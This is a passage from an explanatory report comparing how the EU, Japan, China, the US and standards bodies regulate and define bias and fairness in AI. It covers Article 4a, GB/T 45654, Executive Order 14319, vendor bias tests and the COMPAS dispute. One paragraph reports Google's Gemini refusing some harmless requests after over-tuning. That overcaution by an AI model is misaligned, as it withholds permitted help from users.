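They got part of this. The Society for Computers and Law's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reported that the Council's negotiating position restored strict necessity, and the news service Agence Europe confirmed in May 2026 that the final deal did too. The permit-scoring tool is the only example in the recital. The final text limits the kinds of bias that count, but it has no test for how serious the harm would be.

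Civil society groups wanted the whole package rejected. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International, warn that Article 4a could make the use of sensitive data in AI normal instead of exceptional. They consider pseudonymisation weak protection because advanced AI tools can re-identify people in the data. They worry most about systems outside the high-risk class. Most of the Act's other requirements don't apply to these systems, so regulators will have fewer chances to notice misuse.

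The European Disability Forum makes a related complaint in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*. It says companies and public bodies will often decide for themselves whether they need the data, how much they need and whether they have kept within the limits. Information about a disability usually counts as health data, and organisations could use it without asking the people concerned. Sign language data, for example, may include a person's face and movements. The forum fears that disabled people will supply data for products that others profit from.

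The EDF also reports warnings from European networks of equality and human rights bodies. More than 80 children's organisations and experts asked the EU to exclude children's data from Article 4a. The final article does not exclude it.

Lawyers who advise companies have the opposite worry. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), written from leaked drafts, calls the express permission an important step but cautions that very strict conditions may limit its effect. Both the lawyers and the campaigners could be right, because the six conditions may deter a cautious company from collecting the data, while a careless one may collect too much and write a weak justification that nobody reads.

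Nobody has published good evidence on which of these will be more common. The European Commission did no impact assessment because it said its amendments were technical and left no policy options to compare. That is hard to accept for a change that lets employers and public authorities across the EU use data on ethnicity and health without consent. The case for Article 4a is strongest for high-risk systems, whose providers have a duty to find bias and need a lawful way to do it. For other systems, much depends on whether data protection authorities ask to see the records, and the organisations least interested in finding bias can ignore the permission.

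### When the duties start

Providers of Annex III systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring software, must comply with Article 10 from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the original date. For AI in Annex I products, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026, so that providers can lawfully test for bias before Article 10 requires them to.

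The amendment also moved machinery out of the part of Annex I to which Article 10 directly applies. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If the employer's software goes into use in November 2027, it can keep scoring applicants without ever meeting Article 10, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

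EDRi argues that this gives companies a reason to launch systems before the deadline. The data protection authorities had made a similar point about the draft, according to *European data protection authorities issue joint opinion*, a post on Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog. A later start means more systems will be on the market in time to escape the rules.

### The missing standards and Spain's guide

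Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The EU relies on harmonised standards to give words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate" an agreed meaning. A provider that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025.

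In December 2025, AESIA listed two relevant standards as still in development: "Quality and governance of datasets in AI" and "Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems". Agence Europe reported in May 2026 that the necessary standards were not yet available, and in July the European Parliament and Council gave the delay in the standards as a reason for moving the dates.

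The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards or other support tools were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law drops that condition and makes those the start dates. Companies can therefore plan, but they may have to comply with Article 10 before a standard for it is published.

Until then, guides from national regulators are the best indication of what an inspector might expect. AESIA wrote Spain's guide as part of a pilot scheme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements with officials and experts. The guide is not binding, and the agency planned to revise it once the EU had adopted the 2026 changes.

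The guide follows data from planning to deletion. A company first works out what information its system needs for its purpose, then collects data. It measures and improves the quality of the data, chooses samples and features, checks the labelling and analyses the data for bias. An annex covers common sources of bias and ways to assess and treat it, and companies can use a questionnaire to assess themselves. One worked example is a system for deciding which employees to promote.

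The order of the steps is useful for the hiring software because an employer that started with its purpose would have to ask whether "hired" is the outcome it wants to predict before opening the old records. If it started with the records, it would probably use the existing label without questioning it.

AESIA's guide misstates Article 10 in its summary of the law. The article requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", but the summary tells companies that their data sets "will be error-free". The correct text appears on the next page. A company that relied on the summary would be trying to meet the standard in the 2021 draft, which the EU dropped before the Act became law.

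## What do China and the United States mean by unbiased AI?

Japan's guidelines and the EU's AI Act treat bias as something that harms people or groups. The US government's rules for buying AI now use "bias" mainly to mean political slant. China requires companies to prevent discrimination, but its national standard sets a single limit for discriminatory text and banned political text combined.

### China's list of forbidden content

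The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies must take "effective measures" to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data, build and improve models, and run their services. The listed grounds for discrimination are ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health. The list ends with "etc." and doesn't mention political opinion, which Japan's guidelines include.

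A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical requirements for meeting this duty. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but one of its purposes is to support the official registration of services that can shape public opinion. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it.

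An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks. Nine are kinds of discriminatory content, one for each ground in the 2023 measures and one for any other ground. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image, undermining social stability, and promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography. Twelve are commercial wrongs, such as infringing copyright, or violations of people's rights, such as invading their privacy. These 29 make up the standard's category of "illegal and unhealthy information". The last two risks are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

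Under the standard, the provider checks a random sample from each source, such as a website, a supplier or an open data set, before collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the content contains any of the 29 risks, the provider must reject the source. After collection, the provider repeats the check, then filters all the data with methods such as keywords, classification models and human reviewers.

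| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of each type (text, images, audio, video), by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed content |
| The same data, by keywords or a classification model | 10% of the data | 98% free of it |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by technical means | 1,000 test questions each | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
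| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Neither Japan's guidelines nor Article 10 of the EU's AI Act contains numbers like these. The hand check is statistically sound because, with 4,000 random items, the share of bad items in the sample will usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true share. That is precise enough to reliably distinguish a data set that is 3% bad from one that is 5% bad.

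Deciding whether a particular item is bad is much harder. The standard names gender discrimination but does not define it. Providers must work out for themselves how to recognise it in a model's answers, so two companies could judge the same sentence differently and both comply.

A single limit for 29 risks also produces odd results. If 4% of the pages on one website demean women and the rest are harmless, the site passes. If 1% of the pages on another site demean women and a further 5% criticise the government in ways the provider considers harmful to the national image, that site fails, even though its proportion of sexist pages is a quarter of the first site's.

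The hiring records from the earlier example would get a perfect score if a company used them to train a chatbot, because a record such as "Woman, engineering degree, rejected" is not a discriminatory statement. The possible bias is in the pattern across 1,000 such records, and nobody can find it by checking them one at a time. The standard requires several sources for each language and type of data, but it doesn't require the data to represent groups in proportion to their numbers.

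The limit on refusals means a model can't pass by avoiding sensitive topics. A model that refused to discuss gender at all would never produce a sexist answer, but it would fail, because the questions it should answer must cover gender, age, occupation and health. They must also cover China's political system, history and culture, so a model can't safely refuse all political questions either.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing fiercely. CSET also translated a draft of a companion standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and notes that the draft's concept of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Removing this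 criticism would bring the data closer to the Chinese government's standard, but most people elsewhere would call the result politically biased.

### Gemini's images and Executive Order 14319

A mistake at Google strongly influenced the American argument about political slant in AI. In February 2024, users found that the company's Gemini model was drawing Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian people, and America's Founding Fathers as people of several races. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

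Google was trying to correct a real problem. Image generators learn from pictures in which some groups are scarce, so they may draw nearly every doctor as a white man. A varied set of pictures is a reasonable answer to a request for "a doctor", because the user hasn't specified a particular person. But Google applied the same correction to requests for the Founding Fathers, whose appearance is a matter of historical record.

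President Donald Trump used a similar example, without naming the model, in Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025, which appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). At the signing he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that developers have built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

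- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

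The exception narrows the second principle. A vendor can meet the principle's demand for transparency by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. The principle also applies only to judgments that developers "intentionally" encoded, so it doesn't cover a slant that a model picks up from its training data without anyone having chosen it. Most of the bias in the earlier hiring example would be of this kind.

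Trump's order defines DEI to include discrimination by race or sex, the distortion of facts about either, and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. In its 2022 report on AI bias, NIST had told developers to look for the closely related problems of unfairness in people's thinking and in institutions. NIST treated these problems as sources of bias, whereas the order treats such concepts as an ideology that can make a model biased. On the day Trump signed the order, the White House also published an AI plan that recommended removing references to DEI from NIST's risk management framework.

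### What vendors have to disclose

The details came from Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, also known as memorandum M-26-04, repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor of a large language model for at least four things:

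1. an acceptable use policy;
2. summaries of the model, the system or the data, known as "cards";
3. guides or other resources for users;
4. a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

A data card could describe the training data in some detail, but Vought notes that few vendors produce all three kinds of card. A vendor could therefore meet the minimum while disclosing little about the data.

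Agencies can ask for more information if their planned use calls for it. They may ask what the developer did during training that affects factual accuracy, what the system prompt contains and which outputs the filters block. They may also ask about training done abroad and changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. A Chinese company that had removed political content to meet GB/T 45654 would have to disclose this if asked.

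Agencies may also ask a vendor for the methods and results of its own bias tests. Vought's example is a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics, but the memorandum doesn't set a passing score. An agency can end the contract if the vendor breaks it and refuses to correct the problem.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It exempts national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. It focuses on large language models, so an agency that bought the simple hiring model would have to decide whether any of its requirements applied.

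### From "ensure" to "reasonable efforts"

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages contracts for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 trying to turn the principles into a contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts to ensure" that a system followed the principles, while the June draft required them to "ensure" it. The June draft also listed selecting training data as one way a contractor might introduce ideological dogma.

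This requirement would have been very hard to follow. Every developer selects training data, and including or excluding an extremist forum reflects a judgment. Many contractors didn't select the data, because they resell or build on other companies' models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that an industry coalition told GSA such contractors could not "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which runs a platform for other companies' models, asked the agency to withdraw the rule.

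The final clause is much less strict and drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor pays at most 25% of the order's value towards removing the model.

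The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a temporary departure from GSA's normal regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is an important feature, but not when a contractor only uses one internally.

A day later, the Pentagon issued its own guidance. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that a senior procurement official, John Tenaglia, told buyers they must comply with the White House's directives and gave them templates for requests and contracts. Buyers can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase, so two parts of the military could ask the same vendor for different evidence.

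### The retreat from disparate impact

The Trump administration has also turned against an older meaning of bias, the disparate impact of practices that look neutral. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and eliminate use of the doctrine as far as possible. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money.

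Congress wrote disparate impact for employment into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and neither step changed that law. A woman the hiring model rejected could still sue the employer, but she could expect less help from the federal government.

Colorado took the opposite approach in its 2024 AI law, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined this to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. The state later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. After that, in another executive order issued the same day as Vought's memorandum, Trump argued that the law might force AI models to give false results to avoid differences between groups.

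This is a serious objection to some corrections. In the earlier example, a fairness penalty moved the scores for men and women closer together. The new scores predict less accurately whom the employer would have hired. But if the employer had rejected half of the qualified women, the original scores would be a poor guide to who was qualified. Whether the correction makes the model more or less truthful depends on what the scores are supposed to measure, and Trump's principles don't settle that.

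### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

Developers have devised their own measures of neutrality. OpenAI described one in October 2025. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A second model then scores the answers for five faults:

- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering only one side of an issue;
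- amplifying the slant in the user's question;
- dismissing the user's point of view;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed signs of political bias.

Anthropic published a different test a month later, using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might be for an essay supporting a policy, and the other for an essay opposing it. Anthropic's model Claude grades whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model being tested refuses a request. On the first measure, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

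The tests could rank the same models differently. A model that wrote equally inflammatory essays for both sides might do well on Anthropic's comparison of paired answers and badly on OpenAI's test. Both companies also use AI models as graders, and a grader may miss a slant it shares. The results are useful for comparing models, but a low bias score means only that the model seldom did what its developer counts as bias.

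### Can a neutrality requirement avoid taking sides?

The best argument for the requirement concerns people who depend on government systems. Someone who asks a public agency's chatbot about a disputed policy did not choose its developer and can't see its instructions. If the answers lean one way, a private company is influencing what citizens learn from their own government without voters' consent. The Gemini episode shows that developers do build their own judgments into AI systems, sometimes badly. An agency can object to hidden instructions without having a complete theory of neutrality. Trump's order also applies only to what the government buys, and it lets vendors satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosure.

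The main objection is that someone still has to decide what counts as ideological. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says the term could mean very different things to different people. McSherry accepts that the government should test models for bias but worries that officials could label content ideological as an excuse to reject a company. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, calls the requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

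Equal treatment, the obvious criterion, can conflict with accuracy. Suppose an official asks a model whether the employer in the hiring example discriminated against women. If the model has only the records, it should explain that they could have come about in several ways, which is both truthful and even-handed. But if an investigation shows that the employer turned away half of the qualified women, an answer that still gives both sides equal weight would be misleading.

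Supporters of the requirement can reply that a model should be neutral on questions of value and seek the truth on questions of fact. This works well for many topics. For example, a model can report what is known about the effects of a tax without recommending it. But people also disagree about which questions are factual. Psychologists can study whether unconscious bias affects hiring, yet Trump's order lists unconscious bias as part of an ideology.

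A better reply is that without a rule, developers make these judgments themselves, and customers may never find out how. This is a good argument for disclosure but a weaker one for letting officials define neutrality. Developers can make different choices, which buyers can compare, while a single government test would push every vendor in the same direction. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, told Will that GSA's final clause leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did, but still gives an official some room to pressure a vendor.

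Much therefore depends on whether vendors can see the tests. Pullin and colleagues point out that GSA's June draft would have let the government keep its benchmarks secret until it acted against a contractor over a biased result. Secret tests are harder to cheat on, but vendors have to guess what the government means by bias until a contract is at risk.

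## How do the documents define fairness?

Most documents on AI bias tell developers to be fair without defining fairness. Some define only its opposite, such as unlawful discrimination or unfair bias. Others list several statistical measures and let the developer pick one. The same 1,000 hiring records can be biased under one definition and acceptable under another.

In those records, the employer hired half of the men and a quarter of the women. The records would be the same whether it had rejected half of the qualified women, a third of them or none.

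### Undefined terms

China's standard for generative AI doesn't define gender discrimination, and Japan's 2023 draft, as Kyodo reported it, didn't explain what "biased" meant. Without a definition, an employer can call its hiring records biased because men did better, or unbiased because they accurately show whom it hired, and nobody could prove either claim wrong.

### Discrimination that the law already prohibits

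The EU AI Act takes its standard from other laws by referring to "discrimination prohibited under Union law". Like US law, EU equality law covers both treating someone worse because of their sex and applying neutral-looking rules that put one sex at a disadvantage. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

An employer would struggle to defend turning away half of the qualified women and none of the qualified men. Even if it hired every qualified applicant, it might have to defend how it defined "qualified". ISO/IEC give the example of résumé software that favours years of continuous service, which disadvantages carers returning to work. If the employer had such a rule and most of the carers were women, a court would want to know whether the job really required unbroken service. The records don't show whether it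 did, but a gap as large as 50% to 25% gives a court good reason to ask.

This approach sensibly holds software to the same rules as human recruiters. Developers will find it hard to apply to a data set, though, because equality law judges how an employer treats people. The provider has to predict how a court would view the decisions of a model it hasn't trained yet.

### Disadvantage without a good reason

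Japan's definition of unfair bias dates from version 1.1 of its AI guidelines, published in March 2025, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. The definition protects individuals as well as groups, and bias can be unfair without being illegal. For example, a model that gave lower scores to everyone from one small town would be unfair if nobody could give a reason for it, even if no law protected them.

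The two ministries behind the guidelines use "bias" for anything from a skewed sample to a prejudice, so they need the word "unfair" to distinguish the harmful cases. In the English text of version 1.2, a bias is unfair if it causes "disadvantages to specific individuals or groups that cannot be rationally explained". Anderson Mori & Tomotsune translate the earlier wording as biases that "cannot be reasonably justified".

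These are different tests. Suppose the employer rejected qualified women because its biggest customer preferred to deal with men. That preference explains the rejections, and someone could call them rational because they protected sales, but few people would consider them justified. Although the ministries refer readers to the Japanese original for accuracy, "justified" fits better with their instruction to judge the remaining bias by respect for human rights.

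If "justified" is the right reading, the employer treated women unfairly in the two histories where it rejected qualified women. Its treatment of women was fair in the other history, as long as the job requirements were reasonable. The records alone still don't show whether the treatment was fair.

### Fair use of personal data

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), instead defines fairness in terms of how organisations use personal data. Under its guidance *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023), an organisation should use personal data only in ways that people "would reasonably expect", and never in ways that could have "unjustified adverse effects" on them. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of a 2025 change in the law.

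The first half of this definition, unlike the other definitions, covers whether the 1,000 applicants expected the employer to train software on their applications. If they applied years ago for a particular job and nobody told them about the training, using their records could be unfair even if the employer had hired men and women at the same rate. ICO (2023) makes a similar point about a private company that scans thousands of faces a day in a public place without proper safeguards. The system doesn't become fair or lawful just because it is equally accurate for every group.

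ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* describes a bank whose system tends to give women lower credit scores. Equality law may allow this apparent discrimination if the bank can show that the system is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". ICO also warns that complying with data protection law does not guarantee compliance with equality law, or the reverse, and a British employer has to satisfy both.

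### ISO/IEC's list of measures

ISO/IEC define bias broadly, as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". They decline to define fairness because it varies across cultures, generations and political opinions. A bias can be fair, such as a preference for licensed lorry drivers. Treatment can also be unbiased but unfair. A university that rejects every job applicant treats them all the same, but the qualified ones would call that unfair.

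ISO/IEC list measures of fairness instead of defining it. An organisation decides which groups to compare, chooses a measure and justifies that choice, and sets the largest difference it will allow, which ISO/IEC call "delta". The table shows three of the measures applied to the employer's past decisions, with the figure for men first.

| Measure | What should be equal | Half of qualified women rejected | All qualified applicants hired | A third of qualified women rejected |
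|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants hired | 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% |
| Equality of opportunity | Share of qualified applicants hired | 100%, 50% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 67% |
| Predictive equality | Share of unqualified applicants hired | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

A fourth measure, equalized odds, combines equality of opportunity with predictive equality.

The employer can calculate only demographic parity from its records, because the other measures require knowing who was qualified. The gap of 25 percentage points is too large if delta, the largest gap allowed, is 10 points, and acceptable if delta is 30. ISO/IEC don't recommend a value for delta.

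Their advice on collecting data is less neutral. For a system that sorts people into two classes, they suggest aiming for the same ratio of positive to negative examples in every group. The employer's records have one hired man for each rejected man, but one hired woman for every three rejected women. Making those ratios equal would impose demographic parity on the training data, even if the employer had hired every qualified applicant. A developer who followed this advice could choose a definition of fairness without noticing.

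All this comes from the 2021 edition of the ISO/IEC report. Singapore's standards shop now lists a 2026 edition, so some details may have changed.

### A survey of 65 documents

Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, looked at how people define fairness outside academic journals. In July 2025 they ran four Google searches and took the first 100 results from each. They kept complete, public, non-academic documents in English, such as blog posts, reports and technical articles, and discarded those that didn't address their questions. This left 65 documents with 78 passages on the definition of fairness. The five most common kinds were:

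| Kind of definition | Passages | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination or equal treatment | 18 | 13 |
| Dependent on context, ethics or social norms | 18 | 11 |
| Based on sensitive attributes, such as gender or race | 13 | 10 |
| Formal or causal models | 9 | 8 |
| Statistical criteria, such as equal true positive rates | 8 | 5 |

Three documents appear in both of the last two rows, so only 10 of the 65 contained a formal or statistical definition of fairness. The other 55 offered little help to engineers who wanted a measure they could calculate.

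The exact counts deserve some caution. A phrase such as "equal treatment regardless of race" could belong in the first row or the third, and the researchers at first disagreed about where to put a sentence on equality of opportunity. They also counted a description of social scoring systems as an indirect definition, although it gives an example of unfairness without defining fairness. The counts also give a blog post the same weight as a government guideline. Still, the low number of statistical definitions matches the official documents, most of which don't commit to a measure either.

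Nguyen and colleagues also found that passages defining fairness seldom covered how to manage it during development, so an engineer could read a good definition and still not know how to apply it.

### Should the rules name a measure?

In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise the Act for having no measure of fairness. They cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal, but their criticism also applies to the final law. If developers don't know what a regulator will measure, they can't tell whether they have complied. Teodorescu and colleagues argue that the resulting risk of liability will discourage investment, and that biased systems may stay in use because nobody has said what to test.

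Their remedy is a public dashboard on which companies would report several measures, including demographic parity and equalized odds, after a yearly self-audit. A flag would show whether an independent auditor had checked the results.

The dashboard would prevent selective reporting. Under the present rules, the employer could publish only its figures for predictive equality, which are perfect in all three histories, and omit the others. But Teodorescu and colleagues would still let the user select the criteria to suit the application. A developer would know what to publish but not which results were good enough, so much of the uncertainty about compliance would remain.

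A law that names a fairness measure also has to define it correctly, and even experts can get this wrong. Teodorescu and colleagues define equalized odds as equal true positive rates and equal *false negative* rates. In hiring, these are the shares of qualified people whom the model accepts and rejects. The two shares always add up to 100%, so the second condition is redundant.

The ICO makes the same mistake in an example about loans. Under the mistaken definition, a model passes if it accepts qualified men and women at the same rate, even if it also accepts a fifth of the unqualified men and none of the unqualified women. That model would fail under the ISO/IEC definition, which compares false positive rates.

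People who defend the lack of a fixed measure argue that fairness depends on how a system is used. ISO/IEC points out that age may be an unacceptable factor in hiring decisions but a critical one in decisions about medical treatment. The ICO suggests equality of opportunity as a possible test for loans, but notes that aid may be better distributed unequally, in favour of those who need it most.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that a ranking can fail demographic parity only because gender correlates with something relevant, such as education. Correcting the ranking could then make it less useful. The employer would have this problem if it had hired every qualified applicant.

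Ferrara also warns that fixed thresholds work badly for small groups. Suppose an employer avoids bias by using a lottery to hire 40% of its applicants. A group of 10 applicants still has about a 38% chance of a hiring rate below 32%, which is four-fifths of 40%. For a group of 400, the chance is below 0.1%. A law that treated every result below four-fifths as proof of bias would punish many innocent employers that had few minority applicants.

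The legal argument for leaving fairness undefined is that courts judge discrimination case by case. Whether an employer's practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim depends on the facts, including what else the employer could have done. The ICO warns that statistical techniques for fairness may conflict with UK equality law. For example, an employer that gave women a lower pass mark to equalise hiring rates could face a claim from men it rejected.

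This is a good reason not to decide the case on a number alone, but courts are a poor source of guidance for developers. Courts rule only after someone has sued, and a rejected woman knows that she was rejected but doesn't see the difference between 50% and 25%. The developer has to choose training data long before any ruling.

The argument from context only rules out a single measure for every use of AI, but a regulator could still choose a measure for each important use. The American four-fifths rule already does this for employment, giving employers a figure to check in advance while still letting them defend a bad result. Similar rules for lending or school admissions, with an allowance for small groups, would address much of the critics' complaint without applying one formula to every case.

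### Who chooses when the document does not

Without such rules, the organisation that builds or uses the system chooses how to define fairness. The ICO tells organisations to pick a measure that suits their context and objectives, and calls it good practice to record which one they chose and why. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Fairness* tells officials to document their own definition, explain why it suits the use, and reconsider it in light of feedback and results. The definition must also comply with anti-discrimination law.

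People inside an organisation may disagree about what is fair. ISO/IEC describe a university that uses AI to award scholarships. An admissions officer wants to spread the awards across regions, while a professor wants one for a particular student who suits a research project. ISO/IEC accept that there may be no design that satisfies both, and advise the university to be open about its priorities, but don't suggest whose priorities should win.

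Engineers may often make the decision. In the documents that Nguyen and colleagues studied, 55 passages concerned model training and techniques for reducing bias, while only 14 concerned principles and policy. An engineer who adds a fairness penalty to a model has to specify what to equalise, whether or not a manager has discussed it. The applicants have no say unless someone consults them, as the ICO recommends.

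ISO/IEC suggest that organisations settle the groups, the measure and delta before testing, and the ICO wants them to decide on their approach at the very beginning. An employer that waits until it has the results could choose a measure it already knows its model passes.

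## Why can a system not meet every definition of fairness at once?

An employer has to choose a definition of fairness, because several of the best-known ones conflict when two groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the outcome the model predicts, and in the hiring records it is 50% for men and 25% for women. Nearly every real model makes mistakes, and with base rates like these it will fail at least one definition, as would a human recruiter.

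### The criteria as formulas

Let *Y* be the true outcome (1 for a qualified applicant, 0 for an unqualified one) and *Ŷ* the model's decision (1 for accept, 0 for reject). P(*Ŷ* = 1 | woman) is the probability that the model accepts a woman. Adding conditions after the bar narrows the group.

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | man) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | woman)

Demographic parity reflects the view that groups should share jobs or loans in proportion to their numbers. It appeals to people who distrust the records, or who think past injustice caused the group differences they show. Hardt, Price and Srebro object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that an employer could satisfy it by choosing qualified men and unqualified women, as long as the percentages matched.

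They propose equalized odds instead, which compares people with the same true outcome:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, man) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, woman), for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0

When *y* = 1, each side of the equation is a true positive rate (TPR), the share of qualified people the model accepts. When *y* = 0, each side is a false positive rate (FPR), the share of unqualified people it accepts. The idea is that equally qualified people should run the same risk of a mistake. Equalized odds also gives the employer a reason to collect better data on women, because a model that is accurate only for men does not satisfy it.

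Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for *y* = 1. A qualified woman must have the same chance of being selected as a qualified man, and mistakes in favour of unqualified people don't count.

Predictive parity reverses the condition:

P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, man) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, woman)

Each side is a positive predictive value (PPV), the share of accepted people who are qualified. Under this definition, a favourable prediction should mean the same thing for everyone. Otherwise a recruiter would have reason to trust the model's recommendations of men more than its recommendations of women.

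Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, rather than comparing group averages. People may accept this principle but disagree about who counts as similar. For example, an applicant who took five years off to raise children may or may not be similar to one with the same degree and no break. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, point out that the measure of similarity has to come from outside the method, and that people seldom agree on one.

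### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between these criteria became widely known in 2016 because of COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Race is not one of its inputs. Officials in many parts of the United States use it to help decide bail, sentencing and parole.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they were arrested again in the following two years. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats every score above "low" as higher risk. Unlike in the hiring example, a positive prediction here is bad for the person.

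| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, among those with no new arrest (FPR) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low-risk label, among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk label (PPV) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the top two rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups (bottom row). The two sides were dividing the same mistakes by different totals. The 805 black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly labelled higher-risk were 45% of black defendants with no new arrest, but 37% of those with a higher-risk label. For white defendants the figures were 23% and 41%, so the comparison reverses when the total changes. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia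 of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate with the wrong total.

The gap in false positive rates can cause harm. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the two penalties were 12 months apart, ProPublica's figures imply that black defendants who would not have reoffended would receive, on average, about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not have reoffended either.

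However, ProPublica made a mistake in assembling its data that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The mistake also distorted the predictive values, but it hardly affected the error rates, because each error rate covers only people who had the same outcome. The data also counts arrests as reoffending, so the outcomes may carry label bias.

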